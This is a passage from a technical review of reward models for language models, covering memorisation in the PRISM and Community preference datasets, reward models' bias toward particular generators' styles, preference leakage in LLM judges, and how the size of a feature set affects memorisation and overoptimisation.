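The training method may have contributed. For PRISM, the team added the user margin to the loss, with values borrowed from *Llama 2* that run from 0 for the closest quarter of pairs to 1 for the most clear-cut. *Llama 2* subtracts this margin from the score difference, so a clear-cut pair needs a wider gap to reach the same loss. For a pair with a score difference of 1.0, a margin of 1 raises the gradient from 0.27 to 0.50, nearly twice the push. (The formula printed in the new paper adds the margin, which would weaken the push, but it also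 contains an obvious misprint.)

Community showed the same pattern without a margin in its loss, so the loss cannot be the whole cause. This evidence is weaker, though, because Community users did not rate responses on a scale. The team instead estimated the strength of preference from prompts that several users had answered, and only about 2% of prompts could be used for this as they were.

Close pairs may also be hard to memorise in three passes. Zhang and colleagues found the most memorisation in texts of medium difficulty and little in the hardest ones, because even models trained on the hardest texts failed to learn them. When two responses are nearly identical, a reward model has few differences to memorise. If that is why close pairs are memorised less, training would be failing on them more than favouring clear-cut pairs, and longer training would spread the memorisation more evenly.

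### When the usual winner loses

On PRISM, generator identity contributed most to memorisation on average. The reward models never saw the generators' names, so they must have relied on recurring features of the text. The reward models' average scores ranked the 21 generators in almost the same order as people's ratings did (rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85). About nine in ten pairs of generators were in the same order in both rankings.

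Suppose the user in the South African example had instead preferred Flan-T5's "Jacob Zuma". The runs that never saw this user's choices would still give GPT-4's answer an 84% chance of being preferred, and so would give the user's actual choice only 16%. In the runs that did see them, the gradient on this pair would start at about 0.84, roughly five times the 0.16 it would have been if the user had preferred GPT-4's answer. Over three passes, the network might learn enough about this prompt and these two answers to raise the probability of the user's choice to, say, 60%. Counterfactual memorisation would then be 0.60 − 0.16 = 0.44, compared with 0.08 when the user preferred GPT-4's answer.

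These numbers are again invented, but they match the pattern in the study. When a usually preferred generator lost, predictions were moderately worse for pairs in the training data and much worse for held-out pairs. The drop was largest when the winner was one of the least preferred generators. So the reward models learned a general preference for certain generators and memorised the training pairs that went against it, but still applied that preference to new pairs.

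This fits with the finding about strong preferences. The margin records how strongly a user preferred one answer, whichever generator wrote it, so a pair in which someone strongly preferred the weaker generator's answer has a large margin and is also an exception.

Some of the general preference may be justified, since better models tend to write better answers. But the ranking of generators depends on the dataset. Kirk and colleagues compared PRISM with Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between chatbots, and found that GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM while open models such as Zephyr-7B did much better. The ranking also changed with the subject. Zephyr-7B did well in conversations about controversies and poorly in ones where users could ask anything, and Claude 2 did the opposite. A reward model that has learned a fixed ranking of generators will therefore misjudge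 responses on some subjects, even within PRISM.

Generator identity looks less important by another measure in the study by Verhoeven and colleagues. Used alone, it explained 27% of the variation in the training probability but only 2% of the variation in counterfactual memorisation, compared with 21% for the user margin. The two measures are hard to reconcile. Generator identity may matter mostly in combination with other features, for instance when a weaker generator's short answer beats a stronger one's long answer. It is safer to say that generator identity strongly affects what the reward models predict than that it is the main cause of what they memorise.

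The team split the data by user, so the training data for every run contained other responses from the same generators. The held-out probability therefore measures how well a reward model does with new users, and mostly new prompts, when it has already been trained on responses from those generators. The paper recommends that benchmarks hold out some generators entirely. Its results suggest why a reward model might fail to transfer to a new generator, since a learned order of 21 generators does not include the new one. They do not measure how large the failure would be.

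### A recruitment wave

In Community, people whose education ended at secondary school or earlier made up about 14% of users but supplied 22% of the pairs. Predictions were worse for their pairs than for other users' pairs. The gap was larger when the pairs were held out of training, so memorisation of their pairs was high.

The team found no clear difference in these users' English or choice of topics. They differed from other users in that about nine in ten had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised this trait through the users' prompts and preferences.

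When one user from the second wave was held out, most of the others were still in the training data. If the reward models had learned to recognise the group and predict its preferences, they should have done well on its held-out members, but they did worse. It seems more likely that they memorised these users' individual choices without learning a pattern that applied to held-out users. The users may have had varied tastes, or some may have chosen carelessly, and a model can memorise random choices but not predict them.

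### Length, compliance and the exceptions

In contrast to the user margin, length and complexity mattered more than twice as much on PRISM for held-out pairs (0.36) as for pairs in the training data (0.15). On held-out pairs, the reward models tended to favour the longer and more complex response. On training pairs, they could partly rely on the memorised outcome instead. Counterfactual memorisation was therefore high when the user had chosen the shorter response, and low or negative when the user had chosen the longer one.

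Kirk and colleagues had tried to prevent length from affecting PRISM's ratings by instructing all 21 models to limit responses to 50 words. Longer responses still received higher ratings, although length, formatting and refusals together explained only 6% of the variation. The reward models evidently learned from even this weak link.

The result for length comes mainly from PRISM, where the correlation between a feature's difference and its contribution to memorisation was −0.78 for the number of tokens and −0.95 for the number of distinct words. The longer the chosen response, the less the reward models had to memorise. In Community, the correlations were −0.23 and +0.07. Llama-3.3-70B's four answers to a prompt may have been too similar in length for a clear rule to form, or length may be a weaker sign of quality when one model writes every response.

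Compliance had a similar effect. Predictions were best when only the chosen response did what the user asked, and worse when only the chosen response refused. Memorisation also rose when the chosen response contained disclaimers or the model's comments on its own answer. According to the paper, the reward models generalise to compliance but have to memorise refusals. This finding also comes from PRISM, because only about one Community pair in 10,000 had a refusal in just one of its responses.

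Sycophancy contributed little overall, but one form of it mattered, which was accepting the user's framing of an issue without question. When only the chosen response did this, held-out predictions became worse, so these reward models had not learned to favour the behaviour.

To look for features outside their list of 84, the team trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that encodes each input using a few variables from a fixed set. Its input was the difference between a language model's representations of the two responses in a pair. The set had at most 32 variables, and about four were active for any pair. GPT-5 described each variable after comparing pairs on which that variable was strongly active, and a smaller model checked the descriptions on other pairs.

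The PRISM results largely agreed with the regression. Pairs that the reward models got right whether or not they had been trained on them tended to have long, neutral, compliant chosen responses. The most memorised pairs often had very short chosen responses, sometimes a single word. Pairs with middling probabilities on both axes often concerned politically charged topics, on which users could reasonably disagree. The regions of the map were much harder to tell apart in Community.

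This confirmation is weaker than it may appear, because the variables were partly selected to differ between regions. The first version of the autoencoder gave many nearly identical variables, so the team also trained it to predict which region of the map a pair came from. Some of the descriptions also fit their variables only loosely, with correlations as low as 0.22.

### When memorising helps

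Memorisation is not necessarily a fault in a reward model. Feldman showed that on some kinds of data a learner must memorise to reach the lowest possible error, and his argument helps separate the useful exceptions above from the useless ones.

He treats data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as bird species photographed in different settings. A few are common and a long tail of others are rare, so some appear in the training set exactly once. If a learner cannot work out the label of such an example from the rest of the data, it has to memorise it to get the next member of the subpopulation right. For correctly labelled data, Feldman proves that

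expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the learner gets wrong).

Here τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once in the training set. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation, and each of these that the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/50,000 to its error. Getting all of them wrong would add about 8 percentage points (0.17 × 0.47). With ten equally common labels, a guess would be right one time in ten, which reduces the increase to the 7 points that Feldman reports.

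Some one-off examples come from subpopulations so rare that they will practically never appear again, so memorising them has no benefit. But a single example is not enough to determine whether similar ones will follow, so a learner has to memorise these along with the useful ones. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, adds that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful rare ones during training.

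Later experiments support the theory. Feldman reports that accuracy fell significantly when he and Zhang removed memorised examples from image datasets. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the idea on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help models handle new combinations of rare features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, finds that the evidence supports the theory but warns that memorisation may do harm when many labels are wrong.

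PRISM contains at least one plausible case of useful memorisation. In about 1% of its pairs, one response was in English and the other was not. When the user preferred the non-English response, predictions were worse for held-out pairs but not for pairs in the training data. Memorising that one person who wrote in Portuguese preferred a Portuguese answer could help predict what the next person who writes in Portuguese will prefer.

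The pair in which "Jacob Zuma" beats GPT-4's answer is different, because comparisons between a strong and a weak generator are common in PRISM and the reward model can learn the usual outcome from the rest of the data. Feldman notes that memorising a wrong label from a well-represented subpopulation is unnecessary and can be harmful. If the user had a reason that other users share, such as wanting a bare name, the reward model would do better to learn that reason than to memorise the outcome, which would help only with the same question and similar answers.

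Feldman's argument also casts doubt on the advice that reward models should memorise close and controversial pairs. When labels can be wrong, he multiplies the penalty for not fitting an example by the margin by which its recorded label is more likely to be right than the alternatives. If 60% of people would choose response A and 40% response B, that margin is 0.2, and memorising one person's choice is a fifth as useful as it would be if everyone agreed. For a pair that splits people evenly, memorising one person's choice does not help predict the next person's. Memorising pairs with a large user margin may therefore be a better use of memory than Verhoeven and colleagues suggest, provided other people would feel the same way.

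Deciding this would require measuring what Zhang and colleagues call counterfactual influence, the effect that including one training example has on predictions for another. Verhoeven and colleagues measured only how including each pair affected predictions for that same pair. The closest evidence in their study is held-out accuracy, which fell by 2 points on PRISM and 3 on Community over the two extra passes. On balance, whatever the reward models learned or memorised after the first pass slightly worsened their predictions for new users.

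## Do reward models favour the style of particular language models?

A reward model can favour one language model's style only if that model's responses can be distinguished from those of other models, and chat models' responses usually can. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each. The classifier correctly identified the source of 97.1% of held-out responses, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

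Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. A classifier distinguishing four sizes of Qwen2.5 was 59.8% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. Classifiers could barely detect changes in how a single model samples its words, telling two sampling methods apart at most 60% of the time. The differences between models also carry over to new prompts. A classifier trained to distinguish four smaller open models on a largely synthetic set of dialogues was still right 92.4% of the time on prompts from real users.

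Sun and colleagues altered the five chat models' responses in various ways and trained a new classifier on each version to find out which properties of the text matter.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| The same, with the words in random order | 88.9% |
| Markdown formatting only | 73.1% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
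| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice is evidently a large part of what identifies a model, since putting the words in random order lowers accuracy only about six points more than removing the punctuation does. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "overall", for example, while Claude more often used "according to" and "based on". The models could still be identified when asked to avoid formatting or to keep to 100 words. In the group of four open models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4% with the first instruction and 93.0% with the second.

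The classifier was trained on paraphrases, so its accuracy shows that paraphrases of different models' responses still differ, perhaps more in content than in wording. GPT-4o tended to add background and detail, while Claude kept to the essentials, and a faithful paraphrase preserves that difference. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) cites other attribution studies in which the source remained identifiable after paraphrase or translation. If a generator's "style" means whatever identifies it, then style includes some of the content.

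Language models also pick up each other's writing style through training data. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen2.5 model on responses from Llama and another on responses from Gemma, a classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. In another test, they left one model out of the classifier's training and checked which known model the classifier assigned its responses to. It assigned 82.8% of Grok-2's responses to GPT-4o. An unseen generator may therefore write enough like a familiar one for a reward model to treat the two alike.

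A classifier trained to identify which language model wrote a response will use any available clue, whereas training encourages a reward model to use only the clues that help predict preferences. On PRISM, reward models did seem to use clues to the generator's identity, which was among the strongest predictors of their behaviour. Verhoeven and colleagues also cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2026) as evidence that reward models give too much weight to model identity.

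### Comparing reward with typicality

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five public reward models favour the style of particular language models. It measured how typical each response was of a given language model, then checked whether more typical responses got higher rewards. This method does not require knowing which model wrote each response.

The first step is to take the log-probability that language model m gives to response y after prompt x, and divide it by the length of the response in bytes:

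s_m = ln P_m(y|x) / bytes(y).

Dividing by bytes makes the figures comparable between language models that split text into tokens differently. On its own, though, s_m mostly reflects how predictable the text is. A stock phrase is probable under almost any language model. The second step removes this by subtracting the median over the other models in a panel:

Δs_m = s_m − median of s over the other models.

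In an invented example, Qwen2.5-7B gives a 300-byte response a log-probability of −90, or −0.30 per byte, and the median for the other models is −0.36 per byte. Δs is then +0.06, so the response is more typical of Qwen2.5-7B than of the other models, though a different language model may well have written it.

The last step is to rank all the responses by Δs and by reward, then calculate Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. A positive value means that responses typical of model m tend to get higher rewards.

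The panel had ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The responses came from a dataset with 24 generators and prompts from real chatbot users. Fein and colleagues used 2,400 prompts with two responses each, so they calculated each correlation from 4,800 responses. Three of the five reward models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which uses the same training procedure on different base models (the language models from which reward-model training starts). The other two came from the Allen Institute for AI and OpenAssistant.

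The table gives the correlations for six of the ten language models, with the base model of each reward model in brackets. The margins of error are about 0.02 to 0.03.

| Response typical of | Allen (Llama 3.1 8B) | Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | Skywork (Qwen3 8B) | Skywork (Qwen3 0.6B) | OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
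| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Average size, all ten | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Fein and colleagues describe the individual correlations as reaching 0.2 to 0.4 in size. The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in one ranking that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.1 therefore accounts for 1% of the variance in reward ranks, 0.2 for 4%, and 0.4 for 16%. The largest correlation they found, 0.37, accounts for 14%. The shares for the ten language models cannot be added up because they overlap, since each Δs is measured against the other models.

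If typicality and reward both roughly follow bell curves, then for two responses drawn at random, the one more typical of the language model has the higher reward about 53% of the time when the correlation is 0.10, and 63% when it is 0.37. The average effect is therefore small, but the effect for Qwen2.5-7B is large enough to matter when other differences between responses are slight.

### Style, quality or the prompt

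None of these correlations shows that style itself affects reward. The probability a language model gives to a text depends on its content as well as its wording, and a capable model tends to give correct answers a higher probability than a weak one does. If quality had a correlation of 0.5 with Δs for some capable model and 0.6 with reward, and style had no effect on reward, a simple linear model would still give a correlation of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 between Δs and reward. That is higher than the correlation for Qwen2.5-7B in four of the five reward models.

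Differences in quality could explain some of this pattern. All five correlations are positive for Qwen2.5-7B and negative for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model from the same series. The three Skywork reward models also have positive correlations for Llama 3.1 and negative ones for the older Llama 2. But quality alone doesn't easily explain why Qwen2.5-7B has a higher correlation than the newer Qwen3-8B with every reward model.

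The results for Llama 2 are a better sign that something besides quality affects rewards. Given the same responses, OpenAssistant's model tended to give higher rewards to those typical of Llama-2-7B, while Skywork's tended to give them lower rewards. Quality can't explain both tendencies. However, the OpenAssistant model is unreliable. It scored 26.4% on a benchmark where guessing gets 25%, and its rewards on that benchmark rose strongly with length, so the higher rewards it gave to responses typical of Llama 2 may be due to their length.

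Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up these preferences from public preference data, in which responses from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families are common. This can't fully explain why OpenAssistant's reward model favours Qwen2.5-7B, because the reward model dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024, so it could not have learned Qwen2.5's style from Qwen2.5's responses. It may have learned it from earlier models with a similar style, or it may be responding to quality or length.

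Another problem is that the correlation pools responses to different prompts, while Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only within a prompt. If a reward model gave high scores to all answers to maths questions, and Qwen2.5-7B assigned relatively high probability to mathematical text, the correlation would be positive even if Δs had no bearing on which answer to a given question scored higher.

The same paper shows how much this can matter for length. On one set of responses, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.32 in absolute value when the prompts were pooled, but only 0.10 within prompts. Fein and colleagues argue that the within-prompt figure is the relevant one for best-of-N selection, but they do not report a within-prompt correlation for style. Their style correlations remained significant when they replaced the median with a mean, divided by tokens or characters instead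 of bytes, or changed the panel, but none of these checks controls for the prompt or for the response's length or quality.

### Does the base model matter?

A reward model might also favour responses from models in the same family as its own base model. According to Fein and colleagues, this effect appeared in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with responses from 20 language models. On average, reward models ranked responses from their own family slightly higher.

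The Skywork reward models differ mainly in their base, so they allow a rough check of whether reward models favour the style of their own base's family. The Llama-based reward model had a correlation of 0.19 with typicality for Llama-3.1-8B, and the Qwen-based one had 0.17. For Qwen3-8B, the correlations were 0.08 for the Llama-based model and 0.06 for the Qwen-based one, so the Qwen-based model favoured Qwen3-8B's style slightly less, if anything. These differences are within the margin of error. They do not rule out a small family effect, because the panel contained three other Qwen models, and subtracting the panel's median partly removes any style the family shares.

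Even if a reward model clearly favours responses from its own model family, the reason could be ability rather than style. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from different base models on the same data. The one based on Qwen2.5-7B got 71.6% of the maths questions right, and the one based on Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned Llama model, got 57.9%. If Qwen models write more correct maths answers and a Qwen-based reward model is better at recognising them, it will rank its own family higher on maths regardless of style.

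Malik and colleagues also found that a reward model's base model affects reinforcement learning. They used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. With reasonably accurate reward models from its own lineage, the policy performed about as well as a version trained with DPO. Results were significantly worse with reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, even though these scored well on the benchmark and Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both descend from the same Llama model.

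Fein and colleagues think that sensitivity to style could be part of the reason. This seems doubtful to me as a matter of direction.

A reward model that favoured the style of related models would give the policy higher rewards, but there is no obvious reason why that should make the policy better at maths or instruction following. Reward models trained on different prompts from the policy also gave worse results, so a mismatch in training may worsen results even if the reward model has no preference for a style.

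### Judges and the students of related models

The clearest evidence of favouritism concerns judges. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how judges score a "student", a language model fine-tuned on another model's responses. They define preference leakage as the inflation of a student's score because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. The two may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or they may belong to the same family.

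In the main experiment, the models that wrote the training data also served as judges. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Mistral-7B and a copy of Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They used versions with no instruction training, so that these students would not already have another chat model's habits. The students of each pair of models then answered the same questions from the benchmarks Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805), and the judges compared their answers.

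The leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own judge than with the other judge. Each student's result is the win rate from its own judge minus the average of the win rates from the two judges, divided by that average. The score is the mean of the two students' results.

Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, so the excess is 10/50 = 20%. Gemini's student gets 60% from Gemini and 40% from GPT-4o, which is also an excess of 20%, so the leakage score is 20%. For evenly matched students, the score equals the gap between the two judges in percentage points. When one student is much stronger, the score is larger than the gap. If the judges gave the stronger student 85% and 75%, the gap would be 10 points but the score would be 15.6%.

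| Models that wrote the data and judged | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These are averages over the two benchmarks. Because both judges see the same answers, the design controls for much of the difference in answer quality. If GPT-4o's student wrote better answers, both judges should rate them higher, and the score would be near zero.

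However, both large scores involve Gemini, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no bias against each other's students. Perhaps those two judges have similar preferences and Gemini has different ones. If so, the experiment has found one strong contrast, and it is less clear that judges in general favour their own students. The score also doesn't show which judge is mistaken, because it includes no human votes. For example, Gemini might prefer brief responses and teach its student to write them, and some readers would share that preference.

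Further tests suggest that surface features contribute to the bias. The smallest student models had the highest leakage scores, and Li and colleagues suspect that small models mainly learn features that recur throughout the data, such as format. The bias also grew as a larger share of the student's training data came from the related model, and it was stronger on subjective questions.

The Tulu 3 preference data, which Malik and colleagues used to train many of their reward models, contains about 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o. An explicit reward model trained on these comparisons might also learn to favour models trained on GPT-4o's output, but Li and colleagues did not test this in their main experiment, which covered only language models acting as judges.

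### Do favoured generators simply write better answers?

In PRISM, the reward models' ranking of the 21 generators closely matched people's, which gives some support to the view that reward models favour certain generators because their answers are better. But a reward model can rank generators correctly and still exaggerate the differences between them, so that it scores a favoured generator's bad answers above another's good ones. Such exaggeration could explain the large errors on held-out pairs in which the generator people usually preferred lost. Careless choices by some users could also explain these errors, since even a perfect judge of quality would get carelessly judged pairs wrong.

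To separate the two explanations, a test must hold quality fixed while changing which model appears to have written the response. Researchers could adapt Li and colleagues' design to explicit reward models by training two of them from the same base model on the same prompts, but taking the chosen responses from a different language model for each. Both would then score the same new responses. If each gave higher scores to responses resembling the chosen ones in its own training data, quality could not be the reason, although the two might have learned different and equally reasonable standards.

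An easier check would use the 2,400 pairs that Fein and colleagues already have. Researchers could compare the difference in reward with the difference in Δs within each pair, which would remove the effect of the prompt, and a regression could also adjust for length. For questions with verifiable answers, they could compare only correct responses. Fein and colleagues did something similar for length, using short and long correct solutions to maths problems, but not for style. Some difference in quality would remain, because correct answers can still differ in clarity.

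The most direct test would be to rewrite responses in another generator's style without changing the facts or level of detail, then have people vote on the results, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for jargon and other features. An ordinary paraphrase would not be enough, because classifiers still identified the source of 91.4% of paraphrases. Researchers would need to use a classifier to confirm that the rewritten text resembled the other generator's, and human readers to confirm that its content had not changed.

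## Does a larger set of features make a reward model memorise more?

A reward model that uses only length treats "as of my last update" like any other phrase of the same length. Each added feature lets the model distinguish between responses in more ways. That can help it identify good answers, but it also helps it fit chance patterns in one dataset.

### From fourteen features to a whole network

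The smallest feature sets are short lists that people write. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) used 14 features: response length and 13 qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and repetitiveness. A language model scored each response from 1 to 10 on each quality, and a logistic regression learned one weight per feature from preference pairs.

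A score like this reflects a generator's habits and a response's quality only where they affect a listed feature. A linear score needs at least 20 features to match an arbitrary set of average rewards for PRISM's 21 generators, though with 14 it can still favour the generators that write long answers. The features can also be measured inaccurately. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 gave an above-average mark for factuality to a response that attributed the Mona Lisa to "Gian Lorenzo da Sica in the late 18th century".

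Verhoeven and colleagues annotated 84 features, none of which measures factual accuracy. A sparse autoencoder can also find such features without a predefined list. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained one on each of seven preference datasets, using the difference between the embeddings (lists of numbers that a network computes from a text) of the two responses in each pair. They settled on 32 features, of which about four were active for any pair.

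On PRISM, many of these features described whether a response engaged with the question, gave an opinion or kept a neutral tone. On Community, they described content, such as whether a response recommended eco-friendly options. Movva and colleagues attribute this difference to the source of the responses, which came from 21 models in PRISM and one in Community. Features learned from PRISM can therefore encode much of what distinguishes its models from each other, but they are weaker on correctness. The team left out maths and coding questions, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is right.

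Some sparse autoencoders have far more features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes features numbered 58,353 (calculation and programming) and 60,427 (ethical considerations), so its set contains tens of thousands. *SparseRM* (2025) picks a few features from a similarly large set, taken from a hidden layer of Gemma-2-9B. For a test of truthfulness, its ten most prominent features included one for "WRONG, untrue remarks", so features from inside a language model may carry more information about correctness than those from a text embedding. But picking features by how well they predict preference is itself a way of fitting the data. Among 80,000 features unrelated to preference, about 70 would by chance agree with people's choices in at least 55% of 1,000 pairs.

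A reward model that applies a linear score to a frozen embedding has thousands of features. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, used an embedding with 4,096 numbers and asked a language model to propose a few named dimensions that might explain people's choices. For chatbot responses, 15 named dimensions captured 6% of the variation between responses in the embedding, compared with about 43% for the best possible 15. Most of what distinguishes two responses in the embedding therefore lies outside the named dimensions. A linear score on all 4,096 numbers can use this information, including any traces of which model wrote the response, but it can't recover a distinction that the embedding leaves out, such as a wrong digit in a calculation.

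An explicit reward model is usually a network in which all the weights are trained, so its features are not fixed. Training can create a feature for a generator's stock phrases, or for a factual error that the underlying language model encodes enough information to detect.

### How many choices can a linear score memorise?

We can calculate the effect of adding features when the score is linear. Let δ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's, and let w be the model's feature weights. The difference in score is then w·δ, and the model ranks the pair correctly when this is positive.

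Now suppose coin tosses had decided which response in each pair was chosen. There would be nothing to learn, so the model could fit the choices only by memorising them. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the probability that some set of weights ranks all n pairs correctly when there are d features:

P = [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹,

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n−1.

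If a reward model has two features, each possible pair of weights is a point on a plane. Each preference pair defines a line through the origin, and the weights on one side of the line rank that pair correctly. Four such lines divide the plane into eight sectors, and the weights in each sector produce one pattern of choices. If coin tosses decided the four preferences, there would be 16 possible patterns, so the model could fit half of them.

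The probability is one half whenever there are twice as many pairs as features. The formula gives the chance of getting fewer than d heads in n−1 tosses of a fair coin. When n = 2d, there are 2d−1 tosses, so getting fewer than d heads means getting fewer heads than tails, which happens half the time.

Twelve features can therefore fit random choices on 24 pairs half the time. They can always fit 12 pairs, but the chance of fitting 48 is about 1 in 5,800. With 4,096 features, the chance is 50% at 8,192 pairs and falls to about 5% by 8,340, a much sharper drop relative to the number of pairs.

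The theorem assumes that the differences δ are as independent of one another as the number of features allows. PRISM breaks this assumption, because the four responses in an opening turn give six pairs but only three independent differences.

Cover's all-or-nothing count doesn't capture degrees of counterfactual memorisation. A textbook result about least-squares fitting, a simpler method than minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, comes closer to measuring them. Adding a pair to the training data removes some fraction of the error that the model would have made on that pair if it had been held out. These fractions add up to the number of features, d, so their average over n training pairs is d/n. The table uses this formula with n set to roughly 46,000, the number of PRISM pairs that each of Verhoeven and colleagues' runs trained on.

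| Number of features | Random choices the model can fit half the time | Average share of a pair's error removed by training on it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 pairs | 0.03% |
| 32 | 64 pairs | 0.07% |
| 4,096 | 8,192 pairs | 9% |

In this approximation, average memorisation is proportional to the number of features divided by the number of pairs. A pair with unusual features has a larger share of its error removed. A penalty on large weights, which Go and colleagues used, lowers total memorisation.

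### Why training the whole network removes the limit

Both results depend on fixing the features before the model learns from people's choices. Suppose two preference pairs have the same δ in a frozen embedding, but people made opposite choices. No set of weights can rank both correctly. If training can also change the network underneath, it can use any wording that happens to distinguish the pairs to give them different hidden representations, and then fit both.

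The length of the hidden representation therefore no longer limits how many choices the model can memorise. Verhoeven and colleagues trained only a small share of the weights, but this still came to about 20 million, or more than 400 for each training pair. In their check, a network three times as large memorised only slightly more, so beyond this point extra capacity may matter less than how long training lasts.

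The same freedom also lets a trained network find a relevant property that nobody listed. In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) study a two-layer network in a simplified setting where the true reward depends on a single unknown direction among d features. They prove that under certain conditions training aligns a constant fraction of the network's neurons with that direction. Earlier theory had mostly assumed that the relevant features were known and fixed, so it did not address how a network finds them. However, the network in the proof learns from noisy numerical rewards, so the result does not carry over directly to preference pairs.

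### Directions that the training pairs leave open

New responses can vary in ways that the training responses did not. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) starts from the idea that a learned reward may be close to the true reward on typical responses but far from it on atypical ones.

A reward model can be exactly right on every training pair and still be wrong about pairs whose features differ in another direction. Suppose the score is linear in the features, with true weights w* and learned weights w. For two responses whose features differ by δ, the error in the score difference is (w − w*)·δ. However wrong the learned weights are, this error is zero on every training pair if each pair's δ is at right angles to w − w*.

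Suppose a reward model scores responses on accuracy and the number of headings, and headings have no real value. One generator wrote every response in the training data, always with three headings. The paired responses differ in accuracy, so the model learns a weight of 1.1 for it. They never differ in headings, so that weight stays at its starting value, say 0.4. A new generator then writes one accurate answer without headings and one inaccurate answer with five. The accurate answer scores 1.1 and the inaccurate one scores 2.0.

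A penalty on large weights would push the weight on headings towards zero, which happens to be right here. Zero would be wrong if the untested feature were safety warnings and people cared about them.

A larger feature set makes such gaps more likely. With a dozen named features and thousands of pairs, someone can check that every feature varies. In 4,096 dimensions, the training pairs will usually hardly differ along some directions, so the model will estimate its weights along those directions from only a few pairs, with a lot of noise. Small feature sets avoid this problem mostly by leaving those directions out.

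Yu and colleagues show how much accuracy can fall when selection favours responses that the reward model scores unreliably. They used OpenAssistant's reward model to choose among answers to school maths problems from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a generator released after the reward model. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% as the number of sampled answers grew, then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

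The team then trained a small network to predict one of the reward model's hidden layers on typical answers to maths problems. The network predicts badly when an answer is unlike the ones it trained on, so the team subtracted its prediction error from the reward. With 512 answers, accuracy was now 81.1% on the maths problems and 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. Ignoring the reward and choosing the answer with the lowest prediction error did even better on BigBench-Hard, at 22.1%.

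When the small network had to predict the output of a randomly initialised network instead, accuracy on the maths problems with 512 answers never exceeded 74.9%. The unusualness that mattered was apparently the kind reflected in the reward model's own features. One generator wrote all the answers, so the experiment covers only that generator's unusual responses and doesn't show how the reward model would handle another generator's ordinary ones.

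A reward model can fail in this way even when its average error is low. As Higuchi and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model ideally multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model's responses are all equally good, and the reward model scores 99.9% of them correctly and the other 0.1% one point too high. Its mean squared error is 0.001. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the probability of the overrated responses by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to the rest, so they make up about 96% of the trained model's responses.

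### Small and large feature sets compared

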